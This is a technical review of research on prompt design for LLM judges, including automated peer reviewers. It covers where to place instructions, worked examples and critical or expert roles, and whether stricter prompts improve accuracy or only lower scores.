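In a long document, the instruction can be tens of thousands of tokens away from the passage it concerns. In *MGAL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed sentences from United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and asked models to choose the right sentence for each blank. The instructions normally came at the end. When the researchers moved them to the middle, or to just after the opening part, accuracy rose for blanks near the new position and fell for blanks further away.

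One reason is that the models skipped fewer blanks near the instructions. When the instructions were at the end, the models most often skipped blanks near the beginning of the document, and moving the instructions there reduced these omissions. The task was also very hard, with an average accuracy of 21% across 12 models in the standard arrangement, so the result may not apply to tasks that models do well. The answer options normally accompanied the instructions, and if they moved too, their distance from the blank may have mattered as much as that of the instructions.

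A judge that must check every part of a long paper has a similar task. If the result carries over, a judge given its criteria after the paper would check the conclusion more thoroughly than the introduction. It would miss flaws in the early sections because it didn't look for them, which is a different problem from leniency.

### Where to put worked examples

Prompts for judges can include worked examples, such as sample reviews with the scores an expert gave. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) placed a block of five examples at the start or end of either the system message or the user message. The examples came after the question only at the end of the user message. They tested ten open models on eight tasks, from classifying news to solving maths problems.

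Examples mostly worked better before the question, with gains of up to six points. On question-answering tasks, moving the examples from just before the question to just after it changed more than 30% of the answers without improving accuracy. Small models were the most sensitive to placement. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters summarised news articles, examples at the start of the system message improved 49% of the summaries in one collection, while examples at the end of the user message improved 1%.

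Some large models instead did better with examples at the end. On school maths problems, examples at the start of the system message improved 21.5% of Llama 3 70B's answers, while examples at the end of the user message improved 88%. Qwen 72B also did slightly better on science questions with the examples at the end. On the single task Jeoung and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41.3 with the examples first and 52.4 with them last.

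Early examples may help because they show the model how to treat a question before it processes one. Late examples also separate the question from the answer, and a small model may continue the pattern of the last example instead of answering the question. The experiment doesn't test either explanation directly.

Examples contain their own questions and answers, which a model can confuse with the real question. A plain instruction carries much less of this risk, so the advantage of putting examples early doesn't imply that instructions should come early too.

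### Position and channel

Cobbina and Zhou's four positions also help to separate the effect of position from that of channel. The end of the system message and the start of the user message are the same point in the sequence, since nothing comes between them, so moving the examples from one to the other changes only the channel. Moving them from the start to the end of the user message changes only their position. The differences above for news summaries and maths problems are between the start of the system message and the end of the user message, so they mix the two effects.

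*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) compared instructions placed in the system message with instructions placed in the user message. Each prompt asked for a short essay and listed between 10 and 160 rules, such as an exact closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs, and words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. The rules came before the essay task in both cases, and the system message was empty when the rules were in the user message.

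The table shows how often each model followed every rule, and how the share of individual rules it followed changed when 160 rules moved from the system message to the user message.

| Model | Essays that followed all of 10 rules | Essays that followed all of 40 rules | Change in the user message, with 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 11.9% | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 10.0% | +5.1 points |
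| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 23.8% | no clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 9.4% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 31.2% | −8.7 points |

With 80 rules, almost no essay followed all of them in either channel. The better channel depended on the model. One Qwen model did better with the rules in the user message, and the other did slightly worse. Only one of the two Claude models showed a clear effect.

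The smallest of these differences may be noise. With 160 rules, each model wrote only 80 essays per channel. Eliav's confidence intervals seem to count all 12,800 rule checks separately, although a bad essay is likely to break many rules at once. Gemini's loss is larger but has another possible cause. With some layouts of the rules, its replies often contained a fragment of its private checking instead of an essay. If this happened more often when the rules were in the user message, it would explain part of the loss.

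Changing the channel can therefore distort a test of position. If a researcher moves an instruction from the system message to below the paper in the user message, and Claude Haiku 4.5 follows it seven points more often, the change of channel alone could explain the gain. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same change could hide a real benefit of the later position.

### What the developers advise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish prompting guides, but these contain little evidence about placement. Anthropic's guide for its current models, *Prompting best practices*, recommends putting documents of more than about 20,000 tokens near the top, above the question, instructions and examples. It also recommends setting a role in the system message. A review prompt that follows both recommendations has the role first, then the paper, then the criteria.

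Anthropic states in its current guide that putting long documents at the top of a prompt improves performance across all its models, but the guide includes no figures. In a version from October 2025, Anthropic wrote that putting the question at the end could improve quality by up to 30% in tests, especially with several complex documents. Even if that number is right, it is the best case and not the average.

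The advice to put instructions after the material goes back at least to Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023), which tested two early models on multiple-choice questions about documents of 70,000 to 95,000 tokens. The test varied the worked examples, the position of the relevant passage, and whether the model first copied out useful quotes, but not the position of the instructions. Claude Instant 1.2 did worse the further the passage was from the question at the end of the prompt. Adding examples could also hurt when the passage was at the very end of the document, perhaps because the examples pushed it further from the answer. Anthropic reasonably inferred that instructions should go at the end, where the model would recall them best, but didn't test this directly.

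OpenAI gave different advice for GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers. *Using GPT-4.1* recommends putting instructions both above and below long material, which worked better in OpenAI's tests than either place alone. If the instructions are given only once, it recommends putting them above, the opposite of Anthropic's advice. OpenAI doesn't publish the test results.

OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no advice on long documents, but it describes a change to the order of prompts. Starting with GPT-6.2, one of the company's interfaces adds the text of a separate "instructions" setting after the rest of the input. Upgrading to the new model may therefore move a developer's instructions even if the developer doesn't edit them. If a judge's scores then change, the cause could be the new model or the new order.

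OpenAI recommends putting instructions that stay the same between requests in a message at the very start, so that its servers can reuse earlier computation. Causal attention makes this reuse possible. A conference that checks thousands of papers against the same criteria would save money by putting the criteria first, while someone who asks many questions about one paper would save money by putting the paper first. These savings are a reason to choose an order even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

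Google recommends in *Long context* that the question go at the end in most cases, especially when the material is long, but gives no test results for this. In the more general *Prompt design strategies*, it notes only that order can sometimes affect the response, and suggests trying several arrangements.

### Task, length and type of model

Some of the disagreement arises because some of the advice is about questions and some is about instructions. Google's advice is about the question, OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1 is about instructions, and Anthropic's covers both. To answer a question about a document, the model has to compare the two, and Ok and Lee's experiments suggest that this works better when the document comes first. The model doesn't need to make that comparison to follow an instruction to write fewer than 300 words.

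Jeoung and colleagues' results fit this distinction. When they moved the question from first to last, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 24.7 to 56.0, and the Llama model's rose from 35.9 to 58.6. Moving the instruction from first to last added only 7.6 and 3.0 points. There is therefore better evidence for putting the question last than for putting all instructions last. Review criteria are more like questions, because the model has to compare them with the paper. The position of rules about a review's length or format probably matters less, since they are more like the instruction in the mathematics test.

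Length explains why the mathematics test found so little effect and the test on United Nations reports found a clear effect of distance, but not why OpenAI and Anthropic give opposite advice for long documents. OpenAI's finding that two copies of the instructions work best fits the mechanism, since they combine the advantages of both positions.

Reasoning models seem less sensitive to the position of instructions, but the evidence is limited. DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant differences, but it scored 6.4 points lower when the instruction came last than when it came first. A test with ten items could easily miss a real effect of that size. The mathematics results are more precise, but the problems are so short that a non-reasoning model might show little effect too.

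The same move helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hurt Mixtral, although both models had the same task and the same prompts, so neither task nor length can explain the difference. It could be noise, given the small number of items. If it is real, it must come from the models, perhaps from the format of their training data. An order that works for one judge may then be wrong for its replacement, so a developer who changes models should test the placement again.

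## Does a critical role make a judge stricter or more accurate?

A role's wording also affects the verdict, wherever the role appears in the prompt. Researchers comparing critical prompts with neutral ones have usually found that the critical ones make judges stricter but little or no better at telling good work from bad.

The AI Scientist, a system for automated machine-learning research that Sakana AI released in 2024, contains an early example of a critical role. Its code includes an automatic reviewer with two alternative system prompts. Both give the model the role of a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue and instruct it to be critical and cautious. The negative version, which is the default, adds an instruction to give bad scores and reject the paper if it is bad or the model is unsure. The positive version instead adds an instruction to give good scores and accept the paper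 if it is good or the model is unsure.

Any reviewer should reject bad papers and accept good ones, so the real difference between the two versions is the instruction for what to do when unsure. That instruction concerns the threshold for rejecting a paper and doesn't help the model work out which papers are bad.

### Ten review prompts on the same papers

*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared ten review prompts on 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated every paper from 1 to 10 with each prompt, and the study compared these ratings with the average of three to five human ratings.

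Five of the prompts built on each other. The baseline gave the model a review form and the role of an ICLR reviewer. Qin and colleagues then added guidelines for reviewers, rules on conduct and ethics, and the role of a conservative area chair, the senior reviewer who oversees the others and recommends a decision. In the last version, they included typical scores from large conferences and told the model to lower its ratings. The other five prompts used a different form and varied the tone or depth of the review.

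The table shows how far the model's ratings were above the human ratings on average, the average size of its errors in either direction, and the rank correlation. The rank correlation is 1 if the model and the human reviewers put the papers in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Prompt | Average excess over human rating | Average size of error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
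| Baseline reviewer | 1.460 | 1.577 | 0.377 |
| Guidelines added | 1.397 | 1.526 | 0.392 |
| Conduct and ethics rules added | 1.399 | 1.528 | 0.399 |
| Conservative area chair | 0.199 | 0.942 | 0.387 |
| Typical scores and lowering rule | 0.052 | 0.961 | 0.321 |
| Standard tone | 1.330 | 1.464 | 0.423 |
| Constructive tone | 1.295 | 1.449 | 0.389 |
| Domain expert | 1.362 | 1.495 | 0.415 |
| Quick review | 1.359 | 1.490 | 0.407 |
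| Critical tone | 0.748 | 1.115 | 0.403 |

The area chair prompt looks like a large improvement over the baseline, since it reduced the average error by 40%. But the rank correlation hardly changed, so the model was about as good as before at telling which papers the human reviewers preferred. Almost all of the improvement came from giving lower ratings. This follows from splitting the average squared error into two parts:

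average squared error = (average excess)² + (spread of the errors)²

The standard deviation of the errors was 1.157 points with the baseline and 1.153 with the area chair prompt. Adding its square to the square of the average error gives an average squared error of 1.460² + 1.157² = 3.47 for the baseline and 0.199² + 1.153² = 1.37 for the area chair prompt. The lower average rating accounts for 2.09 of the 2.10 drop. Subtracting 1.26 points from every baseline rating would have reduced the error by about as much without changing the order of the papers.

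The area chair role probably did not cause even the small rise in rank correlation, from 0.377 to 0.387. That prompt also contained the guidelines and ethics rules, and the version with only those additions had a correlation of 0.399. Adding the area chair instructions to that version lowered the average rating by 1.2 points and the correlation by 0.012. The drop in correlation could be noise, because each correlation has a standard error of about 0.01 with this many papers.

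The role may not be what made the model stricter. Along with the new role, Qin and colleagues set requirements for high ratings, such as clear novelty and strong evaluation for a 6 or above. They also told the model to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when undecided, much like the negative prompt in the AI Scientist. These rules could lower the ratings without any role, and the experiment can't separate their effects from the role's.

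The critical tone is closer to a pure test of a critical stance. The right comparison is the standard tone, because it used the same form. With the critical tone, the model had instructions to look sceptically at assumptions, methods and missing evidence, but not to let a critical style "mechanically downshift scores". Its ratings were still 0.58 points lower than with the standard tone, and the rank correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.403, so the model became stricter but no better at ranking papers.

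The model also scored each paper's soundness from 1 to 4. The rank correlation for soundness dropped from 0.348 with the standard tone to 0.229 with the critical one, the lowest of all ten prompts. A critical stance should have helped most here, because this part of the form is the closest to asking whether a paper has flaws. One possible reason for the drop is that the model gave most papers the same low score, which would leave little to rank them by. The critical tone also did slightly worse on presentation (0.340 against 0.376) and slightly better on contribution (0.335 against 0.327).

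The lowering rule more clearly worsened the ranking of papers. Qin and colleagues told the model to form a preliminary rating and then usually subtract about one point, or up to two for noticeable weaknesses, unless the paper was strong in every respect. The average rating came within 0.052 points of the human average, but the rank correlation fell to 0.321, the lowest for overall ratings. The model had to decide how much to subtract for each paper, which probably introduced new errors.

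Lowering every score by the same amount has its own weakness, because leniency isn't uniform. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek and three other models overrated the papers that human reviewers scored lowest by about 2.4 to 3.2 points, and those in the middle group by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Part of this difference would appear even if leniency were uniform, since some papers are in the lowest group only because their reviewers happened to be harsh. But if the rest is real, a judge needs to become stricter mainly about weak papers, which would also help it tell them apart from better ones.

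Human ratings are an imperfect standard. Two human reviewers of the same paper differed by 1.4 points on average, so a judge that noticed flaws the reviewers missed could correlate less with their ratings and still be better. The prompt comparison used only one model and one conference. It gives strong evidence that these prompts changed DeepSeek's strictness, but weaker evidence that they did not improve its ability to find flaws.

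### Counting the two kinds of error

On tasks with known answers, researchers can count how often a judge passes bad work and how often it fails good work. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) counted both kinds of error on 600 difficult questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Each judge saw a question, an answer written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and the verified correct answer, then decided whether Gemini's answer was right. The researchers tested 60 judge designs by combining ten reasoning models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort.

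Accuracy averaged 96.5% across designs and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. The kind of error varied much more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that wrongly pass an answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with the most detailed one, and they conclude that detailed prompts make judges stricter.

This measure of leniency can mislead because it is a share of errors. It falls when a judge passes fewer wrong answers, but also when it passes just as many and fails more right ones. Multiplying each model's number of errors by its leniency separates the two cases. The table shows the results for all ten models together and for five of them. Each model made 1,200 judgements with each prompt.

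| Model | Wrong answers passed: minimal prompt | Wrong answers passed: detailed prompt | Right answers failed: minimal prompt | Right answers failed: detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 330 | 249 | 76 | 226 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 18 | 7 | 18 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 16 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 22 | 9 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 22 | 4 | 54 |

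Overall, the detailed prompt produced 81 fewer wrong passes but 150 more wrong fails. Total errors rose from 406 to 475 out of 12,000 judgements per prompt, so accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 96.0%.

The models reacted very differently to the detailed prompt. GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss 120b became stricter in the ordinary sense, passing fewer wrong answers and failing more right ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's leniency dropped from 82.6% to 28.9%, yet it passed slightly more wrong answers. It also failed 50 more right answers, so the prompt made it a worse judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash became more accurate, passing fewer wrong answers without failing more right ones, but its leniency stayed at about 97%.

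The detailed prompt didn't use a critical role, but it added 14 worked examples, a five-step procedure and a list of rules. Under one rule, a single critical error made the whole response false, even if the final answer looked plausible. The judge also had to check the reasoning when the final answer was correct. In some of the new incorrect fail verdicts, the judge may therefore have followed the rules and rejected a right answer for faulty reasoning.

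A shorter prompt with four examples had the fewest errors, with 283 wrong passes and 103 wrong fails. Overall accuracy didn't differ by a statistically significant amount between the three prompts, so this is only a hint that a few examples work better than many rules. The correct labels also came partly from the judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct when at least 90% of the designs agreed on an item, and they settled the other 47 items by hand, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would be counted as correct.

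Changing only the model made an average difference of 23.2 percentage points in leniency, compared with 18.1 for changing only the prompt. Across all prompts, leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini may have favoured the answers it judged because they came from another Gemini model. Reasoning effort made no clear difference, with leniency of 69.2% at the default setting and 66.9% at the low one.

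### Strict and lenient personas

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested roles more directly on small open models. The judges compared answers from two language models with reference answers, on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. One of the two, Llama 3.1 8B, was also a judge. The strict persona was a "highly critical academic reviewer" who penalises vagueness and missing steps and lowers the score when uncertain. The lenient persona was a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. Both personas went in the system message, before the task, so they had the same position and channel, but the version without a persona had no system message.

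The table shows each judge's percentage accuracy, with 64,824 judgements per cell. The judges either answered with a single word or could reason first.

| Judge | One word: no persona | One word: strict | One word: lenient | Reasoning: no persona | Reasoning: strict | Reasoning: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.3 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
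| Qwen3-4B | 87.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.2 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 75.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8 | 86.7 | 76.6 | 83.7 | 78.3 | 81.3 |

The strict persona gave lower accuracy than no persona in seven of the ten comparisons. It raised accuracy by more than half a point only when Qwen3-4B answered with one word. The lenient persona helped even more in that case, so strictness probably does not explain the gain. Any system message might have had a similar effect, since all six personas that Laddha and colleagues tried improved this judge's accuracy.

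The strict persona hardly changed the accuracy of the two largest models, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, but personas made some of the smaller models less accurate. Phi-4-mini lost almost 12 points with the strict persona when it could reason first, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 10 points with the lenient persona when it couldn't. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the strict persona made Phi-4-mini reject correct answers and the lenient one made Llama accept wrong ones. This is plausible, but the persona results give only accuracy, so they can't confirm which kind of error increased. The personas may also have changed how strict the larger models were, because a change in strictness can leave accuracy the same.

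The strict persona also conflicted with the main prompt, which told the judge to assess only the final answer, not the reasoning steps. The persona told it to penalise missing steps, so a judge that obeyed the persona would mark correct answers wrong when their working was incomplete. Checking an answer against a reference also requires little critical thinking, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily a role can distract a weak judge than of how a strict reviewer would handle a scientific paper.

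### Expert personas

A prompt can also give a judge the role of an expert instead of a critic. Much of the research on such roles measures how well models answer questions. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models personas such as "an expert in math" on 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona improved performance or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, and harmed it on the rest.

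The gains depended on how closely the expertise matched the question. Expert roles that a language model chose for each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation, improved performance significantly on average. Roles that the researchers wrote by hand for a whole subject had a positive but non-significant effect. A single "expert reviewer" role for every paper at a conference resembles these hand-written roles, so it probably wouldn't help much.

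Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that giving the model an irrelevant name or favourite colour sometimes reduced performance by almost 30 percentage points. They measured this with the worst of 12 names or six colours on each task, so a random detail would typically have a smaller effect. Even so, a small difference between a neutral and a critical prompt doesn't show that the criticism caused it, because an irrelevant change of wording might have had the same effect.

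The results differ for open-ended writing. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), Ji, Lee and colleagues ran requests from real conversations with and without the role that the user had assigned. A language model judged the results with checklists, and three people checked a sample of its scores. With the role, the depth of expert content rose by 18 to 20 points for four Qwen models, 7.7 for GPT-5.4 and only 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B, on a scale converted to percentages. It didn't change for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

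All eight models also became worse at following explicit instructions, such as using a set number of sentences or avoiding certain words. The share of responses that met every requirement fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. Compliance fell more for rules about content than for rules about format. A program checked the requirements, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

If the same happens with judges, an expert role could produce a review that sounds more knowledgeable but skips some of the required criteria, though Ji and colleagues didn't test judging. The closest evidence comes from the ICLR comparison, where a domain expert prompt asked for technical depth and attention to hidden assumptions. DeepSeek's ratings with this prompt were almost the same as with the standard tone, and its rank correlation was slightly lower, at 0.415 against 0.423.

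### When strictness is worth the cost

A stricter judge can still be useful even if it is no better at telling good work from bad. When a model checks software for security holes, for instance, a false alarm may cost an engineer half an hour, while a missed flaw could expose the data of every user. It makes sense to accept many false alarms to catch one more flaw. A stricter prompt reduces the total cost when

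(cost of a missed flaw) / (cost of a false alarm) > (extra false alarms) / (extra flaws caught)

Across the ten models in the Stuttgart experiment, the detailed prompt added 150 wrong fails and prevented 81 wrong passes, a ratio of about 1.9. It was therefore worth using if passing a wrong answer was at least twice as bad as failing a right one. For GPT-5.5, the ratio was 11 to 13, so the prompt was worth using even if the two errors were equally bad. It was never worth using for GPT-5.6 Terra or DeepSeek V4 Pro, because they caught no additional wrong answers with it.

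The ratio also depends on how common flaws are. The hypothetical critical role from earlier makes a judge flag 20 more of every hundred flawed papers and 20 more of every hundred sound ones. If 20 of 100 papers are flawed, the role catches four more of them and adds 16 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a missed flaw is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If 80 are flawed, the role catches 16 more and adds four false alarms, so it is worth using even if a missed flaw is only a third as bad as a false alarm.

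A conference can make a judge that gives scores stricter without a critical role by keeping the neutral prompt and raising the score required for acceptance, for example from 6 to 7. This change has a predictable effect and leaves the ranking the same, whereas the critical prompts in the ICLR comparison changed the ranking slightly, usually for the worse. Changing the prompt makes more sense when the judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, because there is no required score to raise.

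A critical prompt may also make sense when people want the written review more than the score. A sceptical reviewer might describe more real flaws, which would help authors and editors even if its ratings were no more accurate. But it might also invent more flaws. Qin and colleagues compared only the scores, so their results don't show whether the critical prompt produced better criticism.

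## Does placing the role before the content change the judgement?

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by moving a critical role from before a text to after it and measuring whether the judge became stricter or more discriminating. The closest experiments moved the role of a neutral judge, a search assistant or a mathematics pupil. Where researchers measured the effect on the answers, it was small on average but large for some models, and its direction varied among them.

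### Arguments for each order

The argument for putting the role first is that causal attention lets a role change how the model represents the paper only if the role comes before it. If that change helps the model detect real flaws, an early role should improve discrimination as well as strictness.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, found little sign that placing the role before the content changed the judgement in a related task. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether a passage was relevant to a search query, and gave it the role of a good or bad search assistant, such as a "capable" or "unreliable" one. The role itself had a large effect. The model's average confidence in the correct answer was 0.79 with a good role, 0.76 with no role and 0.39 with a bad one.

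To find out how the role affected the answer, Wang and colleagues ran the same prompt with a good role and with a bad one. They then copied the vectors for one part of the prompt from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time. Copying the passage's vectors made almost no difference, though it should have repaired the answer if the good role had led to a better representation of the passage. Copying the role's vectors repaired the answer in the early layers, and copying the final token's vectors did so in the late ones. Copying the task instruction's vectors had a moderate effect in the layers between. The role therefore seems to have affected the answer without much changing how the model represented the passage.

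Wang and colleagues tested the role both before the passage and after it, directly before the instruction. Information about the role took nearly the same route through the model in both orders. The passage's vectors played little part in carrying it even when the role came first, the only order in which they can depend on the role. This weakens the case for putting the role first, but the passages were short and the roles described competence, not strictness. Wang and colleagues also didn't report whether the model's answers changed when the role moved.

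The argument for putting the role last is that much of a critical role usually concerns the threshold for a verdict, such as whether to reject a paper when unsure, and the model needs this threshold only when it forms the verdict. A role at the end is close to that point, while a role at the top may be 10,000 tokens away. If this argument is right, a late role should make the judge stricter but no better at telling good papers from bad ones, and the advantage of placing it late should grow with the length of the paper.

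Distance may matter less than this suggests, because the model can attend to the role again with every token it writes. *As X, Do Y* (2026) reports a small test with eight personas and three tasks. With the persona in the prompt, 16 of 24 texts (66.7%) contained at least one recognisable sign of it, and without it only one did. When the researchers removed the persona's contribution from one layer's vector at the end of the prompt, the share fell only to 62.5%. They conclude that the model keeps drawing on the persona text while it writes. If so, a role at the top of the prompt remains usable, although the test doesn't show how well this works across a long paper.

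Another reason to expect little effect is that reasoning models can restate the role just before the verdict, which should remove most of the advantage of placing it late. But they can't restate the whole paper in light of the role, so any advantage that an early role gains by changing how the model represents the paper could partly survive.

### Moving an impartial judge

*HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test on an actual judge. It introduces a program that searches for good evaluation prompts, each made up of a task description, a set of evaluation rules and the text to score. The task description began with "Please act as an impartial judge" and also set the scoring scale and the answer format. The program tried these three parts in all six orders, with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B judging summaries, dialogue, stories and descriptions of restaurants and hotels.

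Wen and colleagues measured how well the judge's scores correlated with human ratings and estimated how much each order raised or lowered that correlation. Two pairs of orders are especially useful because the orders in each pair differ only in whether the task description comes directly before or directly after the text. The values below appear to be in hundredths of a correlation.

| Position of the rules | Judge | Role before the text | Role after the text |
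|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o-mini | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| First | Qwen2.5-14B | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Last | GPT-4o-mini | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Last | Qwen2.5-14B | +1.2 | 0.0 |

Placing the role before the text gave higher correlations in all four comparisons, but only by 0.001 to 0.012. The standard deviations across tasks were between 0.02 and 0.04, so the advantage could easily disappear or reverse on a particular task. For scale, the standard prompt that the search started from had average correlations between 0.24 and 0.56, depending on the judge and the task.

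The search also tried promising settings more often than others, so these averages come from unequal mixtures of prompts. The best prompt it found for rating story complexity with GPT-4o-mini put the text first and the role last, which was the worst order for that model on average. That prompt differed from the standard one in several other ways, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of order alone.

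Agreement with human rankings reflects how well a judge distinguishes between texts more than how strict it is, so this experiment would not detect a role that lowered every score equally. The role was also neutral, and the scale and format moved with it. The results suggest that the position of the task description has little effect on how well a judge ranks texts, but they don't show whether a critical role makes a judge stricter in one position than in another.

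### Weak and strong mathematics pupils

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, varied the position of a role that should change the model's answers a great deal. They gave seven models 100 school mathematics problems and told them to answer as a pupil either weak or strong at the subject. The weak pupil's role listed difficulties such as careless arithmetic and constant second-guessing, and included an instruction to make realistic mistakes. The researchers ran each condition three times and averaged the results.

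A model that follows both roles should get many more answers right as the strong pupil than as the weak one. The gap between the two accuracies therefore measures how much the role affects the answers. Each role in the order test also specified one of three racial groups (African American, White American or Hispanic), which gives 21 comparisons across the seven models.

GPT-4o played a weak pupil less fully when the role came after the problem instead of before it. Its accuracy in that role rose by 9.7, 2.0 and 8.4 points in the three groups, while its accuracy as a strong pupil changed by less than a point. Llama 3.1 8B played the weak pupil more fully with the role last, and its accuracy in that role fell by 1.0, 5.0 and 10.0 points.

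Senthil Kumar and colleagues conclude that placing the role after the problem narrows the gap and weakens the model's adherence to the role, but their results don't support such a general conclusion. The table gives the gap for each model in percentage points, averaged over the three groups.

| Model | Gap with role first | Gap with role last | Groups in which the gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
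| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 6.8 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.1 | 6.7 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.0 | 8.0 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.3 | 19.0 | 0 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2 | 21.3 | 0 of 3 |

The gap narrowed in 11 of the 21 comparisons, widened in nine and stayed the same in one. The average gap across all models was 9.3 points with the role first and 9.2 with the role last. The conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both Llama models show the opposite pattern. Two open models from one family are too few to tell whether this reflects their training or something else.

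Some of the changes are also small enough to be noise. In the main experiment, the standard errors were about 2 points for GPT-4o's weak pupil and 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B's, so the difference between two orders has a standard error of roughly 3 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Llama. Only GPT-4o's two large changes and Llama's 10-point change are hard to attribute to chance. Senthil Kumar and colleagues describe the effect of order as significant but report no test comparing the two orders.

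The gap between the strong and weak pupils' accuracy is a better measure of adherence to the role than the weak pupil's accuracy alone, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show. With the role last, its weak pupil became 3.7 points more accurate on average, but its strong pupil also gained 2.7 points. Most of the weak pupil's gain was therefore a general improvement unrelated to the role, rather than a sign of weaker adherence.

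The result for o1, the only reasoning model in the test, is little evidence that order doesn't matter for such models. o1 answered at least 98% of the problems correctly in every condition. The weak pupil's role barely affected its accuracy in either position, so there was almost no effect for the order to change.

Senthil Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the contrast between the two pupils' reasoning from 1 (none) to 3 (strong). The order changed these ratings by 0.2 at most. GPT-4o's own weak pupil, for example, showed about as much hesitation and confusion as before but reached the right answer more often. With a critical role, a change of order might likewise alter the score but not the tone of the review. If so, an operator couldn't tell from a harsh-sounding review whether the judge was scoring strictly.

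These results may not carry over to criticism, for three reasons. To play a weak pupil, a model has to get wrong what it would normally get right, and most of the models did this poorly in either order, whereas a critical role requires something that models can already do. The problems were also only a few sentences long, so the role was never far from the answer, and the experiment couldn't test the main argument for putting the role last. Finally, the racial descriptions themselves affected the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's weak pupil scored 74% without one and 88% to 90% with one, so the test of order used a role that had already lost much of its effect.

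### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would compare a critical role with a neutral one, each placed before or after the same papers, giving four conditions. When the role comes first, the prompt would contain the role, the paper, the criteria and the request for a verdict, in that order. When the role comes after the paper, the rest would keep its order. The whole prompt would go in the user message, so that the role's position changes but not the message it appears in.

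The experimenter should pair each sound paper with a copy that has one serious flaw added, such as a conclusion that contradicts the reported figures. The two versions share their topic, length and style, so a judge can tell them apart only by the flaw. The judge reads one version at a time and says whether it has a serious flaw.

The neutral role needs as much care as the critical one. "You are a reviewer for a scientific conference" and "You are a strict reviewer for a scientific conference" are a nearly ideal pair because they differ by one word. But the result might depend on that wording, so the experiment should use several pairs, including some with longer and more detailed roles. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) used a similar design to test misleading advice and found that a bare claim did the most harm late in the prompt, while a claim with an argument did the most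 harm early. The effect of position might likewise differ between short and detailed roles.

The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

(critical − neutral) with the role before − (critical − neutral) with the role after

The neutral conditions are necessary because any sentence between the paper and the request might change the verdict, whatever its content. The experimenter can use them to measure that effect and subtract it from the difference between the two critical conditions.

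The experimenter would calculate this quantity separately for strictness and discrimination. The table gives invented results, using the same measures as before. H and F are the shares of flawed and sound papers that the judge flags, d' is discrimination, and a lower c means a stricter judge.

| Place of the role | Role | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paper | Neutral | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 |
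| Before the paper | Critical | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| After the paper | Neutral | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| After the paper | Critical | 70% | 28% | 1.11 | +0.03 |

The result for strictness is (−0.29 − 0.29) − (0.03 − 0.29) = −0.32. The critical role lowers the threshold in both positions, but by about twice as much when it comes first. The result for discrimination is (1.10 − 1.10) − (1.11 − 1.10) = −0.01, which is practically zero. In this invented case, putting the role first would make the judge stricter but no better at telling flawed papers from sound ones.

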